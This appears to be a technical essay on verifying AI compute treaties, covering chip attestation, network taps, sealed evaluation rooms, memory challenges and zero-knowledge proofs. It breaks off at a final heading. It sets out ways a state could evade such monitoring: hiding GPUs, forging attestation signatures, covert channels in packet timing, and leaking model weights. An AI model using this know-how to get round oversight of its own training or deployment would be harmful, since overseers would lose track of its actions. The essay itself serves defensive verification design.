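Attestation is worth taking seriously for treaties mainly because companies are already paying to develop much of what a verifier would need. But the commercial services only run finished models. A large training run would need attestations from thousands of GPUs, and the verifier would have to be sure that no GPU was missing.

### A log that hides the model

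Gloria Z suggests that the attested software could also keep a log for an outside auditor. Suppose the prover wants to train a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP on 2,048 H100s. Every hour, a monitoring program in the software, which both sides have reviewed, logs the time, the chips in use, the number of operations, and hashes of the weights and data combined with secret random numbers. The entries form a hash chain, so the prover can't remove any without detection.

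If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an hourly entry records about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the run ends after about 271 entries. The verifier adds up the entries and finds a total below the treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip's signature shows that the reviewed program produced the log, and the verifier learns nothing about the weights, the data or any user's messages.

The monitoring program could calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of text, but it would then have to check that the prover hasn't declared a smaller model than the one it ran. It could also read the chip's performance counters, which record low-level activity. Those counters can reveal secrets, as the CounterSEVeillance attack showed, so the program should release only totals over long periods.

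The training code may itself be a trade secret. Gloria Z thinks hiding the weights is probably harmless, because they are only numbers the program operates on, but doubts that a verifier can judge complicated software after seeing only part of it. One solution would be to isolate the secret code so strictly that it could not affect the monitoring program, but the verifier would then have to trust that isolation too.

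A log of this kind takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it lacks a proof's soundness. If the prover compromises the chip, a false log will pass verification, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely such a compromise is.

### When the prover owns the machine

Commercial TEEs protect a customer against a dishonest administrator or a cloud company that cuts corners. Under a treaty, the prover is a state that owns the building, can open every server, and may influence the chip's maker. A state that wants to cheat would try to make the chip sign a false report about its own model, or sign one itself. Anyone who obtains a chip's private key can sign a report about any software without having the chip.

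Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the current protections of both Intel and AMD, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Cloud customers get some protection from the provider's physical security, but here the prover controls physical access to the servers. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, guesses that extracting a key from a TPM, a small security chip found in most computers, costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars, which a state could easily afford. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already warned that existing AI chips might not withstand well-resourced governments.

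An attestation is also better evidence of what software is running than of which machine is answering. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from the attested machine to a compromised one without the user noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected the service that WhatsApp uses for private AI processing. In an inspection, a similar attack might let a compliant server answer in place of the one being inspected.

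### Settings outside the measurement

The prover may be able to cheat without attacking the chip. Software often reads settings after it starts, and if the measurement does not cover them, the program can behave very differently while its hash stays the same. For example, a monitoring program might have a setting that turns off logging during maintenance. The prover could leave that setting on, and the verifier, having reviewed the program, would still find the right hash in every report.

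Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for attestation to fail. They were a major theme of the security company Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's system. Tinfoil addresses them by including a configuration file in the measurement and first running a small program that enforces the file's settings and collects reports from attached GPUs.

If the two sides agree to leave the order or shape of the weights out of a model's hash to keep the architecture secret, two quite different models could have the same hash. A measurement taken at start-up may also become outdated, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system can change programs after the chip has measured them. When someone discovers a serious flaw in the firmware, the verifier should stop accepting reports from machines still using the old version.

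### Who holds the root key?

Every certificate chain ends at a key that the chip's maker controls. In the chain Nvidia describes for its network switch equipment, the root key certifies a second authority at headquarters, which certifies an authority for each factory, and the factory's authority certifies individual devices. A person with access to any of these keys could certify a nonexistent device, whose reports would look genuine.

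The risk of a chipmaker forging certificates is small for ordinary customers, since a company caught doing so would lose its business. But a government could compel or infiltrate the company, and AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American. China would have to rely on American-held keys to check American data centres, and a US verifier would be unlikely to accept Chinese-held keys for checks on Chinese ones. Warhead inspectors also never found electronics that both sides trusted, even though their equipment was far simpler than a GPU.

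Outsiders cannot easily check the chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) combined experiments with "well-reasoned speculations" where Nvidia had published too little about the design. Gloria Z considers this difficulty of auditing the biggest problem with TEEs, and finds the origin of the keys the hardest part of it to accept.

### The second virtual machine

Even a genuine report from an uncompromised chip covers only one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one beside it that runs a different model without monitoring. The monitoring program in the first cannot detect the second, because a TEE is designed to isolate virtual machines from each other.

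The gap differs slightly between CPUs and GPUs. Two virtual machines can share a CPU at the same time. On Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, each GPU belongs to only one virtual machine at a time. But *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* shows a server that runs confidential virtual machines next to an ordinary one, whose GPU has its confidential mode switched off. Some GPUs in a server could therefore supply perfect reports while another trained a forbidden model. The prover could also move a GPU from one virtual machine to another between reports.

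Gloria Z works out how much this matters for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the prover hides 1 percent of them, 100 GPUs perform 10¹⁷ operations a second between them, and they reach the treaty limit in

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

A speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is close to an H100's maximum in the usual 16-bit format. At the more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴, the hidden run would take about 289 days, still less than a year.

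In general, if a prover hides a fraction *f* of *N* chips that each perform *r* operations a second, it reaches a limit *L* after

*t* = *L* / (*f* × *N* × *r*).

To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP within a year at the higher speed, the verifier has to account for all but about 0.3 percent of the chip time in this data centre. With 100,000 GPUs, it has to account for all but 0.03 percent. Attestation could meet this standard only if every GPU had to report at times the prover could not predict and the verifier had a complete list of the GPUs.

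### Can a verifier still trust signatures?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

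Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from advice by the US National Security Agency that 256-bit elliptic curves, the mathematical basis of many digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. P-256 is one of these curves. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Google says it intends Chrome to stop trusting the P-256 keys of the authorities that issue website certificates from 15 March 2027. But Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, stresses that nobody has said publicly what is wrong with the curve.

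If the experts are right, the weakness affects attestation. A 2024 Intel manual shows that the company's TDX reports carry a P-256 signature. Anyone who could calculate the private key from the public one could sign false reports without touching the chip.

Forged signatures would harm both sides. A prover could invent clean reports, a verifier could invent a report of a violation that the prover couldn't disprove, and a guilty prover could dismiss a genuine report as a forgery. Records the two sides exchanged before anyone could forge signatures would keep their value, because a forger can't change the copies the other side already holds. The hashes used for commitments are probably safe too. The post-quantum standards also rely on hash functions, so a serious flaw in those functions would probably have affected the standards.

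A rival state would still worry about the attack even if it is expensive. Hurst argues that a key is more worth attacking the longer it stays in use and the more it signs for, citing device makers' start-up keys as an example. A chipmaker's attestation root has both properties. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) cites cryptographers at Mozilla who see a possible "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. The two companies also reported their findings to the US government, so China would have to consider that American agencies might be the first to learn to forge such signatures.

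The algorithm is harder to change in a chip than in software. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. But Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and RSA-2048, an older type of signature. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography as it replaces its older SGX technology with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. A treaty that relied on attestation would therefore have to exclude some existing machines or use other evidence about them.

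### Chips built for verification

One remedy, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), is to put a separate security processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. An enclosure around both would destroy the AI chip if anyone tampered with it. Both sides would still have to trust the added processor, but it could be much simpler than a GPU, and they could design it together.

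Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Being able to use existing chips is a major advantage because the world already has some 20 million frontier AI chips. But a year later, Baker and colleagues still expected provers to be able to get around both built-in and add-on devices until research progressed substantially. They suggest pilot programmes and attacks by hired experts to find flaws before a treaty depends on the equipment.

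A verifier could also check what an existing GPU holds in memory by timing its answers. In a memory-residency challenge, the verifier asks for a calculation that uses the declared weights and allows very little time for the answer. An H100 can read its 80 gigabytes of fast memory in about 25 milliseconds, but it would need more than a second to load the same amount from the rest of the server. A GPU that was busy with another model would therefore answer too late.

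The challenge would have to cover nearly all of the memory, or a second job could run in the free part. If GPUs spent 1 percent of their time on hidden work that displaced the declared weights, 300 challenges at random times would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one GPU doing it. The verifier would need a trusted clock close to the GPU, because delays on a long network connection can exceed 25 milliseconds. Gloria Z lists such challenges among several partial solutions to the accounting problem and sees no settled design for solving all of it.

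Open chip designs let outsiders audit how a chip is meant to work. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square develop open designs for security hardware, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use such designs. These are small components, though, and the leading AI chips would have to adopt them. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues want a way to scan a finished chip and compare its layout with the published design, but they list this as an unsolved research problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect special verification chips to take six to ten years, which seems a reasonable guess for this approach too.

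The narrower task of recognising a chip might not require the vendor's keys. A GPU contains many groups of processors, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each region of memory. A short program can measure these delays, and their pattern serves as a fingerprint. On one consumer GPU, the typical delay drifted by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. In a test on chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, every chip had a distinct pattern. Timing can also be used to check a server's rough location, by measuring how long its messages take to reach known points on the internet. In one trial, this method used 169 such points and placed a server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre.

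Identifying GPUs by their timing works on existing hardware and requires no secret key, so a verifier could begin trials almost immediately. The verifier would have to distinguish tens of thousands of chips of the same model, which is much harder than distinguishing a test group, and stop the prover from replaying measurements taken from another chip. Timing could help a verifier keep an inventory of GPUs and notice when one went missing, but it would not reveal what a GPU computed between measurements.

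## Can rivals check workloads without a chip both trust?

If the verifier can't rely on a chip's own report, it can record some of the chip's work and have a machine do it again. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early plan for checking AI training in this way. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.)

In this plan, software built into each chip pauses at random moments, hashes the weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash. The prover keeps a training transcript of the settings, the data in order, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors later read the hashes from a random sample of chips, and the prover has to produce a transcript that leads to those hashes.

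Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the run itself. The verifier therefore picks a few short segments between saved copies of the weights, has a machine train from the start of each segment, and tests whether

‖*W*′ − *W*‖ < *ε*,

where *W* is the prover's saved copy at the end of the segment, *W*′ is the recomputed one and *ε* allows for rounding differences. The recomputation takes place in a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides accept and that has no connection to the outside world. The verifier learns only whether the test succeeded.

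Shavit estimated that inspectors in a world with 10 million AI chips would have to examine about 232,000 of them a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require roughly ten times as many inspectors as a limit of 10²⁵.

The plan left open the hard problem of detecting a forged transcript, one that leads to the right weights but hides what really happened. Researchers had already fooled earlier tests of this kind, and a state might use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit suggested that the prover commit to the data and settings before training. The prover would also have to generate the starting weights from a short random seed, so that it couldn't report one long run as several short ones. Reinforcement learning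 would be harder to cover, as it is with zero-knowledge proofs.

Later proposals developed the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues describe one that both sides guard, located away from the data centre. The prover's guards, for example, search people leaving to make sure they carry no storage devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing simple verification hardware in data centres and building a "mutually verified data center" to run checks on secret data. They think rules about data-centre computation cannot be verified today, but expect that five years of serious effort would make this possible.

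Shavit's plan depends on the chip's built-in software and on a cluster that both sides trust. In 2026, Cankaya and co-authors published designs that need neither. The designs record traffic on the cables instead of activity on the chips, and they replace the jointly trusted computer with several computers, each trusted by one party.

### Recording at the cable

The design starts with a closed group of servers that has only a few cables to the outside. The group may be a few hundred chips or a whole data centre. Every cable gets a network tap, which copies the traffic. Cankaya follows a single request to an AI model through the system:

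1. The request enters through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way in many small packets.
2. The tap hashes the packets in fixed groups, without interpreting them, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. The prover receives the same hashes and checks them against its own copy of the traffic. It keeps the plaintext and a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random.
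5. The prover enters the matching traffic into a sealed evaluation room in its own facility, along with whatever the computers there need to repeat the work.
6. The computers check the traffic against the hashes, repeat the computation and test it against the treaty's rules.
7. The room releases an answer in a form that both sides have agreed on.

The plaintext never leaves the prover's site. The prover cannot change it either, because the verifier already has the hashes.

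A single hash may cover packets from several answers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. If two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Hashing packets in groups also keeps the verifier from guessing what was hashed, which would be easy for a single token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about a hundred packets together.

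They also calculate how much the prover would have to store. If 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and every token travels in its own 200-byte message, the data centre sends out

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second.

A year of this traffic fills about 1.26 million terabytes. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. More efficient packaging could reduce the volume considerably.

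Taps on the outgoing cables record little of a training run, because most of the traffic passes between chips inside the group. Cankaya acknowledges in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that such taps can keep the results of hidden work from leaving but can't prevent the work itself. This is still a serious obstacle for a cheating prover, because benefiting from a secretly trained model would require sending out either its weights or its answers, and neither would match the declared work.

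### A gateway that both sides can watch

The tap sits in the prover's building and handles the prover's secrets, but the verifier has to rely on its hashes. Arms control never produced complex electronics that both sides trusted in a role like this. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

The device depends on optical splitters. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so light from one leaks into the other and carries a copy of the signal. It contains no transistors or software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. An optical isolator lets light pass in only one direction. With these two parts, a party can read everything on a cable without being able to change it.

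The verifier supplies the processor that hashes the traffic. A splitter on its output gives the prover a copy of every bit, and the prover recomputes the hashes to check that the output contains nothing else. The processor could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, so the prover's own equipment receives the hashes and resends them as new light at times the processor cannot control. The prover could then alter the hashes, so a second splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to the verifier's processor for comparison.

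The prover might also hide messages in its outgoing traffic, either in packet header fields that it can fill almost freely or in the timing of the gaps between packets. A part of the gateway called an active warden overwrites these fields, holds the packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule.

Some fields need unpredictable numbers, or outsiders could hijack the connection. If one party chose these numbers, it could use them to send messages. Each party therefore commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one party chose its number at random, and both parties can check through splitters that the warden used it.

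Both parties then need to trust only the fibres, splitters, isolators and enclosures. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to swap, so either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

The gateway still leaves the question of who handled the equipment last, because the verifier's processor operates in the prover's building. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the processor continuously. Someone also has to make sure that no untapped cable leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart rate joint monitoring of a data centre's entrances as highly feasible within two years, and cite the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. They would also point cameras at the chips to show that nobody adds, removes or modifies any.

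### The sealed evaluation room

The evaluation room is an information barrier for computations. Cankaya would equip it with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would come from different suppliers and run different software, so a single flaw would be unlikely to affect them all. Splitters would give each cluster the same inputs, and nothing would leave the room unless all the clusters produced the same answer.

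The verifier sends questions to the clusters over a one-way link. The receiving end has no laser, so the clusters cannot use the link to reply. Instead, the prover forwards the clusters' answers and the verifier checks that they are unchanged, as with the gateway's hashes.

Repeating AI work quickly takes GPUs, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Each cluster therefore pairs a small, simple computer, the instructor, with a powerful machine, the executor, which may be an ordinary GPU server. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the result that the prover claimed, so a rigged executor can't just return that result. The instructor then compares the executor's output with the claimed result.

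The prover fails the check if it cannot supply the data or if the data does not match the hash. If the recomputed result differs from the claimed one, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned. If the clusters produce different results, the room releases no answer and the two sides investigate.

Requiring all clusters to agree protects the prover's secrets, because a rigged cluster cannot release anything alone. It protects the verifier less, because the prover's cluster could block an unwelcome answer by disagreeing. But each blocked answer would start an investigation, so the prover could not do this often. The verifier's cluster could also disagree on purpose to leak one bit of secret information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

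The parties would also have to choose between a room in every data centre and a few shared centres. Rooms on site keep the plaintext there but give guards more places to protect. Shared centres are easier to guard, but secret data would have to travel to them. Cankaya prefers rooms on site and thinks one could be as small as three server racks.

### Getting the same result twice

Recomputation can confirm a claim only if honest work gives the same result again. The prover therefore has to use repeatable arithmetic and record the conditions that affect rounding. Cankaya lists these conditions as the chip type, the exact weights, how the chips divided the work, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. During inference, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The room does not need the same chips as the prover, because software can imitate their rounding. Cankaya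 has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, but has not yet made the program efficient.

A looser test would give the prover room to hide information in its answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token when the verifier tolerates small rounding differences. For 200,000 GPUs at full output, that adds up to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

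enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the data centre in less than three days. They regard this as by far the largest gap left in the gateway. Exact recomputation could nearly close it, and they note that DeepSeek has published repeatable software for one of its leading models, apparently with little loss of speed.

The demonstrations so far concern inference. Repeating training steps would need a larger room, but not an impossibly large one. One training step of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 128 H100s could perform in about 13 minutes. They could repeat 300 steps in less than three days, which would give a 95 percent chance of finding a false step if 1 percent of the steps were false. But these 128 chips would have to reproduce the rounding of the thousands of chips used in the original training.

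### Looking for spare memory

Recomputation checks the jobs that the prover recorded. To account for all computation, the verifier also needs evidence that the same machines did nothing else. The timed memory questions described earlier can show that a GPU holds the declared weights. Cankaya also uses them to show that a machine has no free memory.

The verifier fills the server's whole memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and allows very little time for each answer. Random data cannot be compressed, so a server that kept space for a hidden model must have discarded some of it. Fetching a missing piece from another server would take too long, since the request takes one to two microseconds, while reading local memory takes about 0.1. On a well-tuned connection, the timing noise is small enough for the verifier to detect the difference.

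A group of 256 H100s has about 20,500 gigabytes of fast memory. If a prover held back 1 percent of that memory, about 205 gigabytes, 300 questions would have a 95 percent chance of exposing it, by the same arithmetic as before.

Filling the memory also erases its previous contents, including the intermediate state of a hidden training run. Filling the memory of such a group would take tens of minutes, or hours if the verifier also filled the disks. The servers can't do normal work during the test, so the verifier could not run it constantly. The test also does not show what the chips compute between wipes.

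Cankaya would therefore also compare the resources the declared jobs needed with those the site has. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a training run typically uses well under half of a chip's maximum speed, and the unused part could hide a lot of work. The verifier would need to know how long each job should have taken, which it could learn by repeating some jobs on the same type of chip. These checks do not cover sites that the prover has not declared.

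The memory test is at an early stage. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments with memory wiping, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

### What a daily audit would cost

Cankaya regards the sealed room as the main plan and zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement, since proofs would let the prover answer challenges without any verifier equipment touching its data. To estimate the cost, Cankaya's draft uses zkLLM's time for a model with 13 billion weights, about 803 seconds on one GPU per proof. One GPU can therefore produce

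86,400 / 803 ≈ 108 proofs a day,

and 100 GPUs can produce about 10,800. If all of them pass, the rule of thumb from the first section gives an upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, of

3 / 10,800 ≈ 0.028 percent

for the share of requests that broke the rules. The example assumes a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. The audit would take up 0.05 percent of the fleet and check one request in 1.6 million.

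| GPUs producing proofs | Proofs a day | Violation rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 110 | above 2.7% |
| 10 | about 1,100 | above 0.28% |
| 100 | about 11,000 | above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | about 108,000 | above 0.0028% |

Whether this is good enough depends on the rule. A share of 0.028 percent still amounts to nearly 5 million requests a day, which would be far too many if the treaty banned help with biological weapons. The result looks better for a compute limit. If all requests take equal work, 0.028 percent of the fleet's work equals the output of 56 GPUs, which would need about 17 months to perform 10²⁴ operations at the realistic H100 speed used earlier. With only one GPU producing proofs, the prover could hide the work of 5,400 GPUs, which would reach the limit in less than six days.

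The calculation assumes, as in the first section, that the records are complete and closed before a random sample is drawn, and that checks never miss a violation. It also assumes that a proof of a single pass of 2,048 tokens covers a whole request. zkLLM's proofs cover computations in whole-number arithmetic, so the proven result may not exactly match what the GPUs produced.

Leading models are also much larger than 13 billion weights. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as long, because zkLLM's proving time has grown roughly with the square root of model size. The same audit would then need 1,000 GPUs. But the square-root trend comes from much smaller models. If proving time grew in proportion to size instead, the audit would need 10,000 GPUs, or 5 percent of the fleet.

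Recomputation in a sealed room would take far less work. A pass of 2,048 tokens through the smaller model requires about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which an H100 can perform in roughly 0.13 seconds. Imitating another chip's rounding would take longer, but 0.13 seconds is far below 803 seconds. The main burden would be building and guarding the room.

### Prototypes and prices

Many of the parts are already in use. Germany's stock exchange records its trading traffic with 60 tapping devices, and researchers at Rice University have built an active warden for fast network links. But each of these systems has a single operator whom everyone involved has to trust.

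The complete Secure Gateway Device exists only as a Python simulation, which handled about 39 million bits per second. The 100,000-GPU data centre described above would send out about 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect hardware already on sale to handle the full rate, and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates the cost of taps at different places in the network:

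| Location of the taps | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|
| Cables to the outside world | about 0.01% or less |
| Links between chips and storage | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of chips | 0.2–1.5% |

Colossus 1, an xAI data centre, cost about $9.3 billion. The parts to tap its outside cables would cost about $885,000, even if those cables carried 100 times the expected traffic. That estimate does not include the evaluation rooms or the guards, which could easily cost more than the taps.

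### Training traffic and other routes

Taps inside the data centre could record training directly, but the chips exchange far too much data for the prover to store. Cankaya proposes sampling this traffic at random and storing the samples in the taps. It is not yet clear whether the fastest links would still work reliably if a splitter diverted some of their light.

Copper cables are even harder to tap, because no simple passive part can split their signals. Some Nvidia systems connect 72 GPUs by copper within a rack. Tapping those links would require help from the manufacturers and at least a year of preparation before production could start. Google's groups of AI chips can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without sending data through a tap on the cables between groups. At the speed assumed for an H100, 9,000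 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three days. The verifier would have to rely on taps on the outside cables and storage links.

Information can also leave a building without the tapped cables, for example as radio waves or through the power supply. Cankaya considers blocking every such signal unrealistic and aims to keep the total below about a thousand bits per second with enclosures, filters and deliberate noise. At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 205 years to leave. A short answer to an important question could leave in under a second, so this defence is much better at keeping a hidden model inside than at preventing its use. The evaluation room needs stricter protection, because even a few leaked bits could reveal a secret.

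Independent measurements might expose some of the work that taps miss. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies the electric current that GPUs draw. It cites a set of Nvidia H200 recordings that includes training hidden within declared inference.

### Fault or violation?

Hardware in large data centres fails often. Cankaya and colleagues infer from Meta's records of training Llama 3 that unexpected hardware failures occur about once per 50,000 GPU-hours, or 96 times a day among 200,000 GPUs. A failure may cut an answer short, and a prover could stage failures to send hidden signals or to excuse missing records.

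The verifier can't judge each failure separately, but it can compare the total with the expected number. If failures are independent and average 96 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10, so 130 failures in a day would need an explanation but 100 would not. A steady excess of 5 percent would take about a month to detect.

When a check in the evaluation room produces a mismatch, the clusters can repeat it on spare hardware. If the mismatch disappears, the room's equipment was probably at fault; otherwise, the cause lies in the original work or in the prover's declaration. A chance error in one chip should affect only isolated records, so repeated mismatches from the same model would be more suspicious.

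Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system and learn its typical false alarms before they rely on it. A verifier who treated every false alarm as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

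## What does a passed check still reveal?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, so what a passed check discloses depends on the statement chosen. A developer could prove either "this run used at most 10²⁴ FLOP" or "this run used 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step", but a rival would learn far more from the second.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is close to the second. Each step proof carries a public counter of the FLOP used so far. The difference between two readings, divided by the number of steps between them, is the cost of one step. By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token,

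weights × tokens per step = cost of one step / 6.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the right-hand side is about 6.5 × 10¹⁸. A rival who correctly guesses that the batch contains 16 million tokens can calculate that the model has 406 billion weights. A rival who knows only that the batch contains between 8 and 32 million tokens can still narrow the model's size to between about 200 and 810 billion weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that an outsider can infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale. Together, these two facts go further than one might expect. The prover publishes six hashes per layer at every step, so 756 hashes mean 126 layers. A standard language model has roughly

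12 × layers × width²

weights, where the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. With 406 billion weights and 126 layers, the width comes out at about 16,400. The true figure is 16,384. A rival would have the model's two main dimensions without seeing the specification.

The paper responds that developers already disclose both facts under the regulations the design is meant to serve. That may be true of a company that reports to its own regulator, but a defence ministry files no such disclosures with a foreign state.

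Revealing the model's size probably does little harm, because the treaty limit already gives a rough idea of it. If developers train on 20 to 40 tokens per weight, anyone can calculate from the treaty's text that a run using the full 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model with about 65 to 90 billion weights. A rival may learn more about the developer's methods from the counter. Suppose a new entry joins the public hash chain every six seconds, and the rival knows that the run uses 16,384 H100s. The rival can then calculate from the counter that each chip sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its maximum. That percentage measures how good the developer's engineers are. If the developer doubles the batch size partway through, the compute per step also doubles, and the rival learns when the change happened.

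The design's general form of statement would also let the prover keep the counter secret and prove only that it is below the maximum. The verifier would still learn that the run obeyed the limit. But the network tap counts the steps, and 25,700 steps under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can't have used more than 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each on average. A rival who assumes that the developer used its whole allowance can therefore recover the earlier estimate.

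### Hiding the architecture

Earlier proof systems reveal much more. They usually turn each layer of a network into its own set of equations, and the verifier needs those equations to check the proof. *TeleSparse* (2025), a system for proving inference, explicitly assumes that the verifier knows the architecture and that only the weights are secret, and notes that previous work did too. Baker and colleagues cited both this exposure and the cost of zero-knowledge proofs as drawbacks.

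The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why the architecture is the hardest part to hide. A prover can keep the input and the weights as secret values in the equations, but the architecture determines the equations themselves. Some newer systems hide the architecture of convolutional networks, which are often used for images. They prove that a network gives a certain output without revealing how its layers fit together, but they need a larger set of equations and can't use shortcuts that depend on a particular architecture.

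Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the architecture in the secret training specification. The public proof checker and the size of the finished proof would be the same whether the model had 10 million weights or a trillion, so neither would reveal the architecture. The overhead of this secrecy has only been estimated so far.

Zero knowledge also covers only the messages the verifier receives, not the machine that produces them. *ZKCache* (2026) studies an attacker who runs a program on the same machine as the prover. Programs on one processor share a cache, a small, fast memory, so the attacker's program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has used. In EZKL, a tool for proving neural-network computations, two phases of producing a proof use the cache in ways that depend on the model.

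A state could prevent this attack by producing its proofs on isolated machines. Renting cloud servers or letting the verifier install software nearby would be riskier. Even on an isolated machine, proofs for larger models take longer to produce, so the prover should deliver every proof at a fixed time to avoid revealing the model's size.

### Timing, traffic and power

Attestation and network taps hide the content of the work better than its timing and patterns of activity. Gloria Z points out that memory encryption leaves the pattern of memory accesses visible, and that someone who knows when a request was sent may be able to identify the user from changes in traffic. A verifier could send requests to a rival's public AI service at known times and watch which data centre's traffic rises. Over time, it could work out which buildings serve which customers.

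Hashes have the same weakness when the verifier can count them. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each hash covered 150 packets of one token each. At full output, the taps would send

100,000 × 2,000 / 150 ≈ 1.3 million hashes per second.

If the rate falls by two thirds every night, the verifier learns the centre's daily routine. A sudden rise at a defence ministry could be a warning of a military operation.

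Taps between servers could also reveal the size of a model in training. One common way of dividing the work requires every server to receive the full set of weights at each step. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is at least 810 gigabytes per server, minus the part that server already holds. A verifier who knew the method could estimate the model's size from the traffic alone.

The taps could hide the traffic volume by collecting a day's hashes in a Merkle tree of fixed size, filling the empty places with dummy entries, and sending the verifier only the root. The verifier would then sample from the whole tree, so if half the entries were dummies, it would need twice as many samples for the same confidence.

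Power use can also reveal information. Gloria Z notes that training and inference have distinct patterns of power draw and network traffic. A meter that reports every second could therefore show when a training run starts, stops or crashes. A monthly total would reveal much less but would also be much less useful for finding hidden work.

Attestation also gives the verifier an inventory of the chips. Each chip signs with its own key, so the verifier can count them and notice when a group stops reporting, perhaps because the army has taken it. The reports also include firmware versions. The verifier needs these to reject machines with known flaws, but a hostile intelligence agency could use them to choose targets.

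Satellite images and sales records already show some of this information. Baker and colleagues mention satellite images and open-source information as supplements to stronger checks. Some companies also publish figures on how they use their chips. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. An inspection that confirmed the location and approximate size of a large commercial site would therefore reveal little. It would reveal more if it covered small sites, hour-by-hour activity or the division of work inside a military data centre, which satellite images and sales records don't show.

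### Many small answers

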